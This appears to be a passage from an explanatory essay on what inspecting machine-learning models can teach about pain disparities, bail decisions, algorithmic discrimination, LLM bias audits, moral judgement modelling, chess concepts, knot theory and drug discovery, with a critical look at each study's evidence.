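The coefficient *b* is the difference in average pain between Black and white patients whose knees score the same on the chosen measure of severity. If a better measure shrinks *b*, that measure accounts for part of the gap. Pierson and colleagues report that radiologists' grades accounted for 9% of the gap and the network's predictions for 43%. A gap of ten points before allowing for severity would shrink to 9.1 points with the grades and 5.7 with the network's predictions. According to *Assessing Pain Research*, the network also predicted pain 61% better than traditional measures. The review calls the result uncommon because machine learning on medical data more often risks preserving or widening existing disparities.

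This result most naturally suggests that some of the unexplained pain has a visible cause in the joint. But the networks in the pneumonia study could identify which hospital had taken an X-ray, and a network that could similarly infer a patient's race might predict more pain for Black patients without detecting any problem in their knees. Ruling this out requires checking that the predictions also correlate with pain among patients of the same race.

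The evidence comes from the network's outputs, so it doesn't show radiologists which specific signs to look for. It still matters to a patient whose doctor relies partly on the grade when deciding on surgery. If her X-ray contains signs of damage that the grade leaves out, a low grade is a poor reason to doubt her pain. *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* treats the study as an example of building a model to remedy a disparity, whereas most work on fairness looks for harm that models cause.

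### Judges and the people they jailed

After an arrest, an American judge decides whether to release the defendant until trial. The decision is supposed to depend on what the defendant would do if released, which a model can also try to predict. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used such a model to evaluate the decisions of judges in New York.

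Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Released defendants with the same age and record are an imperfect guide, because a judge sees things that are not in the file. If she jails a man because he threatened a witness in court, he is probably more dangerous than a released man whose file looks the same. A researcher who assumes the two would behave alike will overrate a model that recommends releasing the jailed man.

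The researchers' solution relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. Here is how the comparison works, with invented numbers:

1. A lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 180 of them commit a crime or fail to return to court.
2. A strict judge releases 800 of 1,000 similar defendants, and 150 of them do so.
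3. The model ranks the lenient judge's 900 released defendants by risk, and the researchers remove the 100 riskiest. If 55 of these were among the 180, then 125 remain among the other 800.

The model and the strict judge have now each released 800 people, with 125 failures for the model and 150 for the judge. The calculation uses only observed outcomes, because the model only jails people whom the lenient judge released. The method can't evaluate releasing someone whom even lenient judges would jail.

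Kleinberg and colleagues report that following the model could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures rest partly on estimated outcomes, because the policy simulation also releases people whom judges had jailed. Judges may also care about things the model doesn't predict, such as violence or racial inequality, but the researchers found that every category of crime could fall while racial disparities shrank.

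This study used the model's outputs to inspect people. The comparison indicates that judges misjudged risk but does not identify what misled them. Two of the same researchers later studied that question with a model of judges' responses to defendants' faces. The comparison also cannot settle whether to aim for less crime or fewer people in jail. Its measure of crime is itself a proxy label, because arrest records reflect where the police look as well as who commits crimes.

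### Whether an algorithm is easier to put on trial

*Discrimination In The Age Of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2019) argues that discrimination should be easier to prove when an algorithm is involved. The paper starts with the difficulty of proving that a person discriminated. An employer accused of discrimination may lie, or may not know why he preferred one candidate. In a well-known experiment, fictitious résumés with white-sounding names got 50% more calls from employers than identical ones with Black-sounding names. That is strong evidence of discrimination in general, but a rejected applicant can't use it to show that a particular employer discriminated against her. Comparing her with similar applicants seldom works either. For example, a firm that hired ten people in five years, on the basis of twenty plausible qualifications, has too few cases to compare.

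They then distinguish two things that people call "the algorithm". The *screener* takes an applicant's features and returns a score. The *trainer* is the procedure that produced the screener, and people chose which past cases it would use, which outcome it would predict and which features it would be offered. An investigator who has the records can examine each choice. She can also change one feature of an application, run the screener again and see whether the score changes, which nobody can do with a manager's mind. She does not have to read the code, and the four concede that reading it would not reveal what the screener will do.

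The care-management study fits this account well. Once the researchers knew which label the model had been trained on, they could trace the disparity to it, train a model on another label and measure the difference. If a committee of nurses had chosen the same patients, no comparable experiment could have shown why.

But the argument requires companies to keep the training data, the objective and the screener, and to let investigators use them. Companies often fail to do this. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge the requirement, and warn that without such safeguards discrimination could become even harder to detect than it is now. They repeat in *Algorithms as discrimination detectors* (2020) that the benefit requires changes to law and regulation.

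### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS, the secret risk score that Rudin contrasted with a short rule list, does not meet the condition. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with later arrests. Among defendants who were not arrested again, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Northpointe, which owned COMPAS, answered that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups.

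Both claims can be true. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of people with a high score are rearrested and 30% of people with a low score:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with a high score | 600 | 300 |
| People with a low score | 400 | 700 |
| Rearrested | 480 | 390 |
| Not rearrested | 520 | 610 |
| High scores among those not rearrested | 240 (46%) | 120 (20%) |

People with a high score have the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but among people who are not rearrested, those in group A are more than twice as likely as those in group B to have received a high score. When groups have different rates of rearrest, an imperfect score can't in general match both the chance of rearrest at each score and the error rates across groups. Publishing the formula would not have settled this part of the dispute, because the two sides disagreed about which kind of equality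 a court owes defendants.

ProPublica fitted a regression to the COMPAS scores and found that Black defendants still received higher ones after it allowed for age, sex and criminal record. This suggested that COMPAS depended on race in some further way. Rudin objected that the regression modeled age incorrectly. COMPAS scores appear to vary with age along a curve, and if Black defendants are younger on average, a model that gets the curve wrong can attribute an effect of age to race. Her objection showed that the regression could not establish a further dependence on race, but it did not rule one out. Because the software was secret, investigators could not test for this directly by holding age and record fixed, varying the other answers and seeing which ones changed the score.

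The episode supports Kleinberg and colleagues' condition more than their optimism. Outsiders who cannot run an algorithm have only statistics on its past decisions, which is roughly what they have with a human judge.

### Leaving race out

A common safeguard is to withhold race from the model. The care-management software did so, and so did the three models that Obermeyer and colleagues trained. Race still affected who got help, because it affected the spending that the label recorded. An investigator who changed a patient's race and ran the software again would have found no difference, since race was not an input. A model can therefore pass the test that Kleinberg and colleagues recommend even when patients of different races with the same score are not equally healthy.

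Other inputs, such as postcodes, can also stand in for race, just as wheezing could stand in for asthma. Removing every feature correlated with race would leave little to predict with.

Withholding race from a model can preserve a bias in its data. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of college applications with teachers' recommendations. Suppose teachers rate Black students one point lower out of ten than white students of equal ability. A model without race as an input must treat every rating of seven alike, so it predicts grades that are too low for Black applicants. A model that includes race can learn from past students that a Black applicant's seven goes with the same college grades as a white applicant's eight. Antidiscrimination law often aims to prevent decision-makers from considering race in this way, though Kleinberg and colleagues say its position on this case is not entirely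 clear. Whether equal treatment means ignoring race or correcting for its effects is a moral and legal question, and a model can only be used to measure how much that choice changes the predictions.

### Language models that read résumés and case notes

A language model may infer an applicant's race from a name, a college or a volunteer post, and it has no column for race that a developer could delete. It is easy to test for unequal treatment, because a researcher can send it the same résumé thousands of times under different names.

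Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, ran this kind of audit on commercial and open models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. Earlier tests with simple prompts suggested that telling a model not to discriminate was enough to prevent bias. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, the rates at which models recommended interviews differed by up to 12% between groups. The models favoured women over men and Black candidates over white ones. This racial preference is the reverse of the one that the experiment with fictitious résumés found among employers.

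Karvonen and Marks also studied the models' internal activity where they could access it. They found directions that corresponded to race and gender, much like the concept vectors described earlier, and neutralised them while the models ran. The differences fell below 2.5% in every setting they tried. Inspecting the models' internal activity helped the researchers reduce the bias, but they had found it by comparing outputs.

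*Sociodemographic Biases in Medical Decision Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions that differed only in the patient's described social background. The models recommended advanced scans such as CT and MRI more often for patients described as having high incomes. They recommended mental health assessments for some groups of gay and transgender patients about six to seven times as often as the clinical facts warranted.

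Because only the description changed, it must have caused these differences. Judging whether a difference is a fault also takes medical knowledge, since some illnesses are more common in some groups, and a patient may be better off without an unnecessary scan. Developers have since replaced many of the models in both audits. The hiring audit suggests that a model found to treat groups equally might not do so under a different prompt, let alone after a change of model, so an employer or hospital would need to test the system it uses, with its own instructions.

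## Can a model of moral judgement teach us about morality?

Comparing how a model treats different groups can't settle moral questions, such as whether a fair decision ignores race or corrects for its effects. Some researchers have instead trained models on moral judgements. The largest collection comes from the Moral Machine, an online game about a self-driving car that cannot avoid killing someone. The player chooses which of two groups dies by deciding whether the car stays in its lane or swerves. The groups mix twenty kinds of character, including girls, old women, doctors, criminals, dogs and cats. People in more than 200 countries made about 40 million of these choices.

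Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, looked for the principles behind 15 million of them, all between two groups of pedestrians. Testing every combination of features was impractical, since there are more than 11,000 combinations of three alone. They did this instead:

1. Train a flexible neural network on the choices, to find out how predictable they are.
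2. Fit a simple, readable model to the same choices.
3. List the dilemmas where the two models' predictions differ most.
4. Work out what these dilemmas have in common and name the missing principle.
5. Add the principle to the readable model, fit it again and return to step 3. Stop when the two models predict about equally well.

The readable model gives each group a value:

*v* = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *u*<sub>*i*</sub>*l*<sub>*i*</sub> + Σ<sub>*m*</sub> λ<sub>*m*</sub>*f*<sub>*m*</sub>

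Here *l*<sub>*i*</sub> is the number of characters of type *i* in the group and *u*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight players give to each one. The term *f*<sub>*m*</sub> is 1 if principle *m* applies to the group and 0 otherwise, and λ<sub>*m*</sub> is the strength of that principle. The chance that a player spares the left group is e<sup>*v*(left)</sup> / (e<sup>*v*(left)</sup> + e<sup>*v*(right)</sup>). The model started with two principles, which lowered a group's value if the car had to swerve to save it or if its members were crossing illegally.

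Suppose a pregnant woman is crossing illegally in the car's path, while a cat is crossing legally in the other lane. With invented weights of 1.0 for the woman, 0.2 for the cat, −0.8 for crossing illegally and −0.4 for swerving, the woman's value is −0.2 and the cat's is 0.2. The model predicts that only 40% of players will spare the woman. In the first version of the study, *Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), the real model predicted 41% and the network predicted 80%, while 78% of players spared her. The model lacked the principle that people put humans before animals even when the human is breaking the law. In the invented example, if this principle adds 1.7 to the woman's value, the prediction rises to 79%.

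### Why the network is a better guide than the data

A more obvious method would be to look for the dilemmas where the readable model differs most from the players' choices. But these differences, called raw residuals, mix the model's mistakes with noise. Let *f* be the true share of people who would make a choice, *g* the readable model's prediction and *y* the share observed, which is *f* plus random noise with variance σ². Then

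E[(*y* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + σ²

If *f̂* is the network's prediction, the difference between the two models is

E[(*f̂* − *g*)²] = E[(*f* − *g*)²] + 2E[(*f* − *g*)(*f̂* − *f*)] + E[(*f̂* − *f*)²]

The network is a better guide to the readable model's mistakes than the raw data when the last two terms add up to less than σ². Suppose the readable model is typically wrong by 5 percentage points, the network by 3, and the data by 10, and that these errors are unrelated. The readable model's mistakes then account for a fifth of the average squared raw residual (25 out of 25 + 100 = 125), but almost three quarters of the average squared difference from the network (25 out of 25 + 9 = 34).

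This method works only with enough data to make the network accurate. Agrawal and colleagues assumed they had enough once the network predicted better than the readable model. The method also misses mistakes that both models make, because their predictions match and the dilemma never appears on the list.

Raw residuals can mislead researchers. The largest came from a dilemma in which 99.4% of 649 players killed four people to spare a dog and three cats. The readable model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In the 44 most similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of players killed the humans. A researcher who trusted the raw residual would have looked for a principle that favours pets. Agrawal and colleagues call this data point noisy, but chance alone could hardly produce it. If the network's prediction was right, about 110 players should have killed the humans, give or take about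 ten, but about 645 did. A fault in collecting the answers seems more likely.

### The principles and the new experiments

The first round suggested two principles, putting humans before animals and the young before the old. Agrawal and colleagues recognised these as two of six contrasts that the game's designers had deliberately varied, so they added the other four: more lives or fewer, female or male, fit or fat, and high or low status. So the method had partly recovered the game's design, though nobody had told the players about the contrasts. Later rounds added principles about pregnant women and doctors, and combinations of principles.

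| Model | Accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Characters only | 71.9% | 0.779 |
| Characters and the two starting principles | 75.6% | 0.814 |
| With the six contrasts | 76.0% | 0.823 |
| After the fourth round | 76.8% | 0.830 |
| Neural network | 76.8% | 0.833 |

The four rounds improved accuracy by 1.2 points, compared with 3.7 points from the two principles the researchers took from moral philosophy at the start. But there was little left to gain, because players disagree with one another. Even someone who knew the majority's choice in every dilemma would correctly predict only 80.4% of individual choices.

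The later rounds also suggested three subtler patterns. Agrawal and colleagues tested these on about 2,000 new participants, after publicly registering their predictions.

- People protect criminals less than other humans. When the alternative was killing a dog, participants spared a criminal 11% to 28% less often than they spared a homeless man, an old man or another man. All 18 comparisons were statistically significant.
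- People excuse children who cross illegally, but less so when an adult is with them. Three of the four predicted differences appeared. Of eight comparisons where the researchers predicted no difference, one showed a difference.
- People give some pedestrians the benefit of the doubt. Where there was no crossing signal, participants treated a woman or an athlete in the car's path as halfway between a legal and an illegal crosser. They treated a man or a large person almost as if he or she were crossing illegally. All eight predictions held.

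The experiments confirmed most of the predicted patterns but did not show why they occur. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that participants thought children could not fully understand that they were doing wrong, and that participants' wish to save someone influenced whom they blamed, but other motives could produce the same choices. The new participants also judged the same kind of picture, so the results may not hold outside the game.

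The method has not spread widely, partly because someone has to find the pattern by looking through a list of dilemmas. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) called this the "method of staring" and gave the job to a language model, which rewrote the readable model's code. In a task where people chose between products rated by experts, the best rewritten model fitted the choices as well as the black box did. This was not a moral task, however. Automation also removes a safeguard, because Agrawal and colleagues wanted a person to name each principle to keep accidental patterns, like the hospital differences in the pneumonia X-rays, out of the model.

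### Whose judgements a model learns

In October 2021, the Allen Institute for AI released Delphi, a language model that labels a described action as good, bad or discretionary. Its developers trained it on 1.7 million examples of people's judgements about everyday situations, without giving it any general principles. Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır (2022), in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?*, tried to find out what principles Delphi had learned. They adapted three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral outlook, and worded each statement in several ways because Delphi's answers changed with the phrasing.

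Delphi's answers ranked personal autonomy above religion and community, and care and fairness above loyalty, authority and purity. They were favourable to every scenario that treated all people's welfare as equally important, and to none that harmed someone for the greater good. Surveys associate many of these views with young, liberal, highly educated Westerners, and Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's answers reflect the views of the people who labelled its training data. This is plausible, but the evidence comes partly from general surveys of American crowd workers, because none of the datasets recorded the annotators' politics.

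The questionnaire results also did not reliably predict Delphi's verdicts on particular cases. Delphi classed diverting a runaway streetcar to kill one worker instead of five as acceptable, although this harms someone for the greater good. It labelled 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention as wrong, including putting ketchup on a Caesar salad. A psychologist might excuse such inconsistency in a person, but a developer who built Delphi's verdicts into a product would be applying them as a policy.

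Models that people can inspect more closely also have problems. Goel, Das and Chopra (2026), in *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, trained a network with only 104,000 parameters on Moral Machine choices and reached 77% accuracy. They then used 20,000 artificial dilemmas to estimate how each character affected its predictions. Including a pregnant woman raised the predicted chance of sparing a group by 12 points, and including a criminal lowered it by 10. But an average over random groups can hide a principle that matters mainly when humans and animals are on opposite sides. Including an old woman lowered the predicted chance by 6 points, slightly more than the 5 points for a cat, even though 67% of players in Agrawal and colleagues' first version spared an old woman crossing illegally rather than a cat crossing legally.

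Goel and colleagues also identified 45 of the 256 neurons in one part of the network as a circuit for weighing the characters. Removing these neurons lowered the network's agreement with the weights inferred from its own choices only from 92.1% to 90.8%, so other neurons must do most of the weighing or be able to take it over.

Morlat, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Morality is Contextual*, studied how circumstances change people's verdicts on the same act. They asked 101 people to blame, support or stay neutral about acts such as lying and stealing in 300 scenarios. Their readable model, COMETH, groups scenarios that received similar verdicts and learns which circumstances distinguish the groups. It matched the majority verdict about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% for language models asked directly. But random guessing among three answers would score 33%, so the language models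 are a weak baseline.

The published example also shows that a readable reason can be wrong. A farmer shoots a stranger who is walking towards his barn at night, and COMETH's list of circumstances includes "armed attacker", although the printed scenario doesn't describe the stranger as armed. The verdicts were 59% support, 24% neutral and 18% blame, which is consistent with 17 respondents. In a sample that small, the 59% would have a standard error of about 12 percentage points.

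### Moral ideas inside language models

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for moral ideas inside 14 language models. They used a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Using short scenarios about each concern, they found five directions in the models' internal activity, similar to the concept vectors described earlier. The directions also distinguished Reddit posts that people had labelled with these concerns, and pushing the activity along them shifted the models' moral answers in predictable ways.

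Yu and colleagues take this as support for the view that morality has several distinct parts, and against the view that all moral judgements come down to harm. The experiments are good evidence that the models use these distinctions, but weaker evidence about morality. The researchers sorted the scenarios by the theory's five categories before they looked for the directions. A language model could probably also separate stories about theft from stories about fraud, even if both acts were wrong for the same reason.

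Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, examined one model's neurons as it responded to 54 moral prompts. About 5% of the neurons they listed had machine-written descriptions containing moral terms such as "fairness". In variations on the streetcar dilemma, changing the mechanism that diverted the streetcar reordered the eight most active neurons more than changing the people at risk did. This could mean that incidental wording shapes the model's moral reasoning, or merely that some neurons respond to words like "lever". Dasdan and colleagues did not alter any neurons, so they could not tell whether these neurons affected the verdicts. They collected only one response per prompt for each kind of measurement, and used no non-moral prompts to show whether 5% is unusually high.

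### From what people judge to what is right

All these models describe judgements that people make or that language models produce. Getting from "most people would spare the athlete" to "the car ought to spare the athlete" requires a further premise, such as that the majority is right about such things, and more data about people's judgements cannot supply it. Fraser and colleagues ask what a machine should do if 70% of annotators think an action right and 30% think it wrong. The percentages alone don't determine the answer. A more accurate description of people's judgements may even be a worse policy. For example, Agrawal and colleagues' improved model includes a principle about fit and fat people that few would want a car to follow.

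There is still a good case that descriptive models can contribute to moral knowledge. The philosopher John Rawls proposed a method called reflective equilibrium. A person starts with her considered judgements, the ones she makes calmly, knowing the relevant facts and without a personal stake. She looks for principles that would account for them. When a principle and a judgement conflict, she revises whichever seems less credible after reflection, until they all fit together. On this view, judgements are evidence that she can later reject, so nobody has to assume the majority is right.

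A readable model can help her find the principles, including some she follows without knowing it. She may decide to keep the excuse for children, since the law makes a similar allowance. She will probably reject the pattern in who gets the benefit of the doubt, because a pedestrian's body size has no bearing on whether he is crossing legally. If she finds this pattern in her own choices, she has a reason to distrust them. People may disagree about sparing a dog rather than a criminal. The model shows her the pattern, but she has to decide what to do about it.

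However, quick choices in an online game are not considered judgements in Rawls's sense. Researchers would have to ask the players again after giving them time and arguments. An inconsistency in the combined data may also not exist in any one person. Suppose three players face these groups:

| | Age | Size | Lawfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | youngest | smallest | middle |
| Group B | middle | largest | lowest |
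| Group C | oldest | middle | highest |

One player always spares the younger group, another the larger group, and a third the more law-abiding group. When they choose between groups A, B and C in pairs, two of the three players spare A over B, two spare B over C, and two spare C over A. The majority's choices are inconsistent even though each player follows a consistent rule. Researchers therefore need a person's own answers to the cases being compared to show her that she is inconsistent.

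The scenarios are narrow too. The game offers two certain outcomes and labels some pedestrians as criminals, which a real car could not know. A player who thinks the car should ignore sex and body size has no way to say so and must still choose a side. The method also can't discover principles about things the game never varies, such as promises or family ties.

### Taking a moral verdict on trust

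Someone might skip this reflection and accept a model's verdict. Philosophers discuss a similar problem with moral testimony, where a person believes that something is right or wrong because someone else says so. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), Alison Hills describes Eleanor, who accepts that eating meat is wrong because a reliable friend tells her. Hills allows that Eleanor may know it is wrong, but argues that she lacks moral understanding. For that, she would have to grasp why it is wrong, explain this in her own words and reach the right conclusion in similar cases.

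In *Second-Hand Moral Knowledge* (1999), Karen Jones defends trusting other people's moral judgement. A man who is bad at noticing sexism does better to believe housemates who notice it than to rely on his own judgement. Such trust requires a reason to think the adviser is reliable. A weather forecaster's record can provide one, because everyone can see whether it rained. A moral model's accuracy score measures only how often the model agrees with the people who labelled the data, so it can't show that either the model or those people are right.

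A readable model makes understanding easier because a user can see that crossing illegally lowered a pedestrian's value. But the weight of −0.8 in the invented example explains only the prediction, not why breaking a traffic rule should count against someone's life. The user has to supply that reason or reject the weight.

Proposals for artificial moral advisers differ in how much of this work they leave to the user. In *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018), Giubilini and Savulescu imagine software that gathers relevant facts and applies the user's moral principles more consistently than she could. Such software avoids imposing the majority's view, but it can apply a bad principle consistently. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), Lara and Deckers prefer software that questions the user's reasons and leaves the conclusion to her. Agrawal and colleagues'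 method would suit this second role if someone fitted the readable model to one person's choices. The software could show her two dilemmas that she had decided differently, point out that only the pedestrian's body size differed, and ask whether she wanted to keep both answers.

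## Have experts learned anything new from a model?

Chess, mathematics and medicine have independent checks, whereas nobody can check a moral verdict against what happens next. A game has a result, a theorem has a proof, and a lab can test whether a drug kills bacteria. These checks make it easier to find out whether inspecting a model has taught experts something new.

### Four grandmasters and AlphaZero

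AlphaZero is a chess program from Google DeepMind that learned by playing against itself, without human games, and plays far better than any person. Its neural network suggests moves and evaluates positions, and a search procedure uses the network to explore sequences of moves. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked inside the network for ideas that human players lack. They then tried to teach these ideas to four grandmasters who hold or have held world championship titles.

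They wanted concept vectors, but they couldn't collect examples of an idea that nobody had named. Instead, they used the search. For any position, it gives the line of play that AlphaZero prefers and some worse lines that it considered. Schut and colleagues looked for the vector *v* that solves

minimise ‖*v*‖<sub>1</sub> such that *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> ≥ *v* · *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> at every move *t*

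Here *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>+</sup> is the network's internal activity after *t* moves of the preferred line, and *z*<sub>*t*</sub><sup>−</sup> is its activity after *t* moves of a worse line. The condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the worse one after every move. Minimising the sum of the absolute values of the vector's entries keeps most entries at zero. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece.

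Most of the resulting vectors were of no use for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters:

- *Teachability.* They took an earlier version of the network that seldom chose AlphaZero's move in positions illustrating the concept, and trained it on some of those positions. They checked whether it improved on the others, and compared it with a copy trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the vectors.
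- *Novelty.* They tried to rebuild each vector from the activity that AlphaZero's games produce in the network, and again from the activity that human games produce. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction. This removed 27.1% of the remaining vectors.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would pass both filters. The novelty filter compares games rather than what players know, so an idea that grandmasters understand but seldom get to use could pass it.

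Each grandmaster solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's preferred lines for those puzzles, and then solved new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

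(The paper gives the last change as 6 points, which would be correct if the result were 7 of 16.) Together, they went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and any set of gains with that pattern and average has a standard error of at least about 0.3. The average gain would still be unlikely to come from chance, but it is much less certain than reported.

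The larger problem is that the study describes no control group. After an hour with AlphaZero's games, a grandmaster may look harder for strange moves, whichever concept the games illustrate. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think such experienced players are less prone to it. In their tests of student networks, they trained some networks on random positions from AlphaZero's games as a control. A second group of grandmasters could have studied random positions too.

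In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first attacked with the bishop, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The advanced pawn weakened Black's king so much that White could later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. Players already knew about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, so the new part was the combination. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterwards.

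AlphaZero supplied the moves, and the filters grouped them into sets that a person could learn from. But neither the researchers nor the players could say exactly what the positions in a set had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned to use an idea that no one has named yet.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, which are quantities that stay the same however one bends the loop without cutting it. Some, such as volume, describe the geometry of the space around the knot. Others come from algebra, including a whole number called the signature, σ. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected that the two kinds were related. The work went roughly like this:

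1. Mathematicians chose about twelve geometric invariants and computed them, along with the signature, for 2.7 million knots.
2. They trained a neural network to predict the signature from these invariants. It was right 78% of the time, so some relation existed.
3. They used gradients to see which inputs affected the output most. Three stood out, and a second network given only those three did almost as well.
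4. They combined the three into a new quantity, the *natural slope*, and saw that it was close to twice the signature.
5. They conjectured a limit on the difference, found counterexamples, changed the conjecture and proved the new version.

The three inputs were a length λ and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, which together describe the shape of a tube around the knot. The natural slope is the real part of λ/μ. For the knot 12a52, λ is 27.72 and μ is −1.28 + 0.51*i*, which gives a slope of −18.6, compared with −16 for twice the knot's signature.

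The first conjecture was that the difference could not exceed a fixed multiple of the knot's volume, plus a constant. To see why it fails, take three strands of a suitable knot that run side by side in the same direction, and twist them around one another. By a formula in Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, each full twist changes the slope by about −9 and twice the signature by about −8. A hundred twists therefore add about 100 to the difference, while the volume stays below a fixed limit. The theorem they proved is

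|2σ − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / *r*³

where *r* is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Twisting the strands creates such a path, so the right-hand side grows too.

The proof constructs a surface bounded by the knot and applies an older theorem about such surfaces. It does not use the network, and it covers every hyperbolic knot (the large class for which these geometric invariants exist), which no dataset could. It does not establish the size of *c*, but the mathematicians think 0.3 may be enough because the largest value they found was 0.234.

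Researchers disagree about how much the network contributed to the theorem. *Illuminating new and known relations between knot invariants* (2022) calls the theorem perhaps the most impressive result of machine learning in knot theory, and says that a saliency map determined which invariants appear in it. Davis (2021) argues in *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* that the network only picked out three of the twelve invariants, and that ordinary statistics would probably have done the same. The slope alone predicted the signature as accurately as all twelve invariants did together, so the relation was simple.

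I think Davis is mostly right, because people invented the slope and found the counterexamples. But he leaves out that the injectivity radius, which repaired the conjecture, was also among the inputs the gradients ranked highly, so the ranking may have helped twice.

Davis gives the network more credit in the same team's second project, on the mathematics of symmetry. A network predicted a short polynomial from a graph that could have hundreds of thousands of nodes. Attribution showed that edges of one type appeared unusually often in the parts of the graph that mattered to the prediction. The network had no labels for edge types, and the mathematicians had not expected the pattern. The pattern led them to prove that every such graph can be split in at least one way that yields the polynomial. As of 2021, they had not proved that every split of this kind works, although the claim held for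 all of the roughly three million graphs they checked.

### What judges respond to in a mugshot

*Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024), by two of the researchers behind the bail study, examines what influences judges' decisions to jail defendants before trial. The researchers trained a network to predict these decisions from mugshots from a county in North Carolina. They report that the photograph alone accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in the decisions.

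The researchers used a second network to generate artificial faces, rather than a heat map, which would have shown only which part of the face mattered. They gradually altered each face in the direction that raised the predicted chance of jail, then showed people the resulting pairs and asked what was different. Other people rated real mugshots for the traits the first group had named, and the researchers compared those ratings with the judges' decisions.

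The first trait was how well-groomed the defendant looked. When the researchers repeated the procedure to find a trait other than grooming, people named a fuller, heavier face. Judges jailed defendants with either trait less often. Demographics and the facial traits psychologists had already studied did not explain this pattern, and people with experience of the courts had not known about it. Much of what the network used remains unidentified, because its prediction still helped to predict judges' decisions after controlling for both traits.

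People described in words what changed when the network was used to alter faces. New ratings of real photographs, together with judges' actual decisions, are good evidence that better-groomed defendants are more likely to be released, but weaker evidence that grooming causes release. A defendant whom the police found sleeping outdoors may look unkempt, but the judge may be responding to his lack of an address. Separating these explanations would require showing judges the same case file with different faces. That would show how judges respond to grooming, but not whether unkempt defendants are more dangerous.

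### A class of antibiotics

In chemistry, researchers can test a model's suggestion directly. For *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning* (2024), Wong, Zheng and colleagues tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory for their effect on the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* and on human cells. They then trained neural networks on the results and used the networks to score about 12 million other compounds.

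To find out what the promising molecules had in common, the team searched each one for a smaller part that the network would still score highly by itself. When many molecules shared such a part, the team treated them as a possible structural class. A list of high scores would have given chemists only individual molecules to try.

They then tested 283 compounds. Those that worked against the bacterium were more likely than the rest to belong to the classes found this way. One class also worked against strains that resist common antibiotics and reduced infections in mice.

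The network identified the chemical structures, and tests in cultures and mice showed that the compounds worked. The compounds would have killed the bacteria even if the explanation had misdescribed the network. The experiments don't show that the part the compounds share is what kills the bacteria. To test that, chemists would alter the part and measure the effect. Tests in mice are also an early stage in developing a drug for people.

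### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

The Alzheimer's case, from 2026, is the least settled of the five. Dying cells release pieces of DNA into the blood. Prima Mente, a company that studies brain disease, trained Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model, on these fragments and other human DNA. The data included methylation, the chemical marks that help control which genes are active. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* reports that the model detected Alzheimer's with high accuracy and complemented leading protein-based tests.

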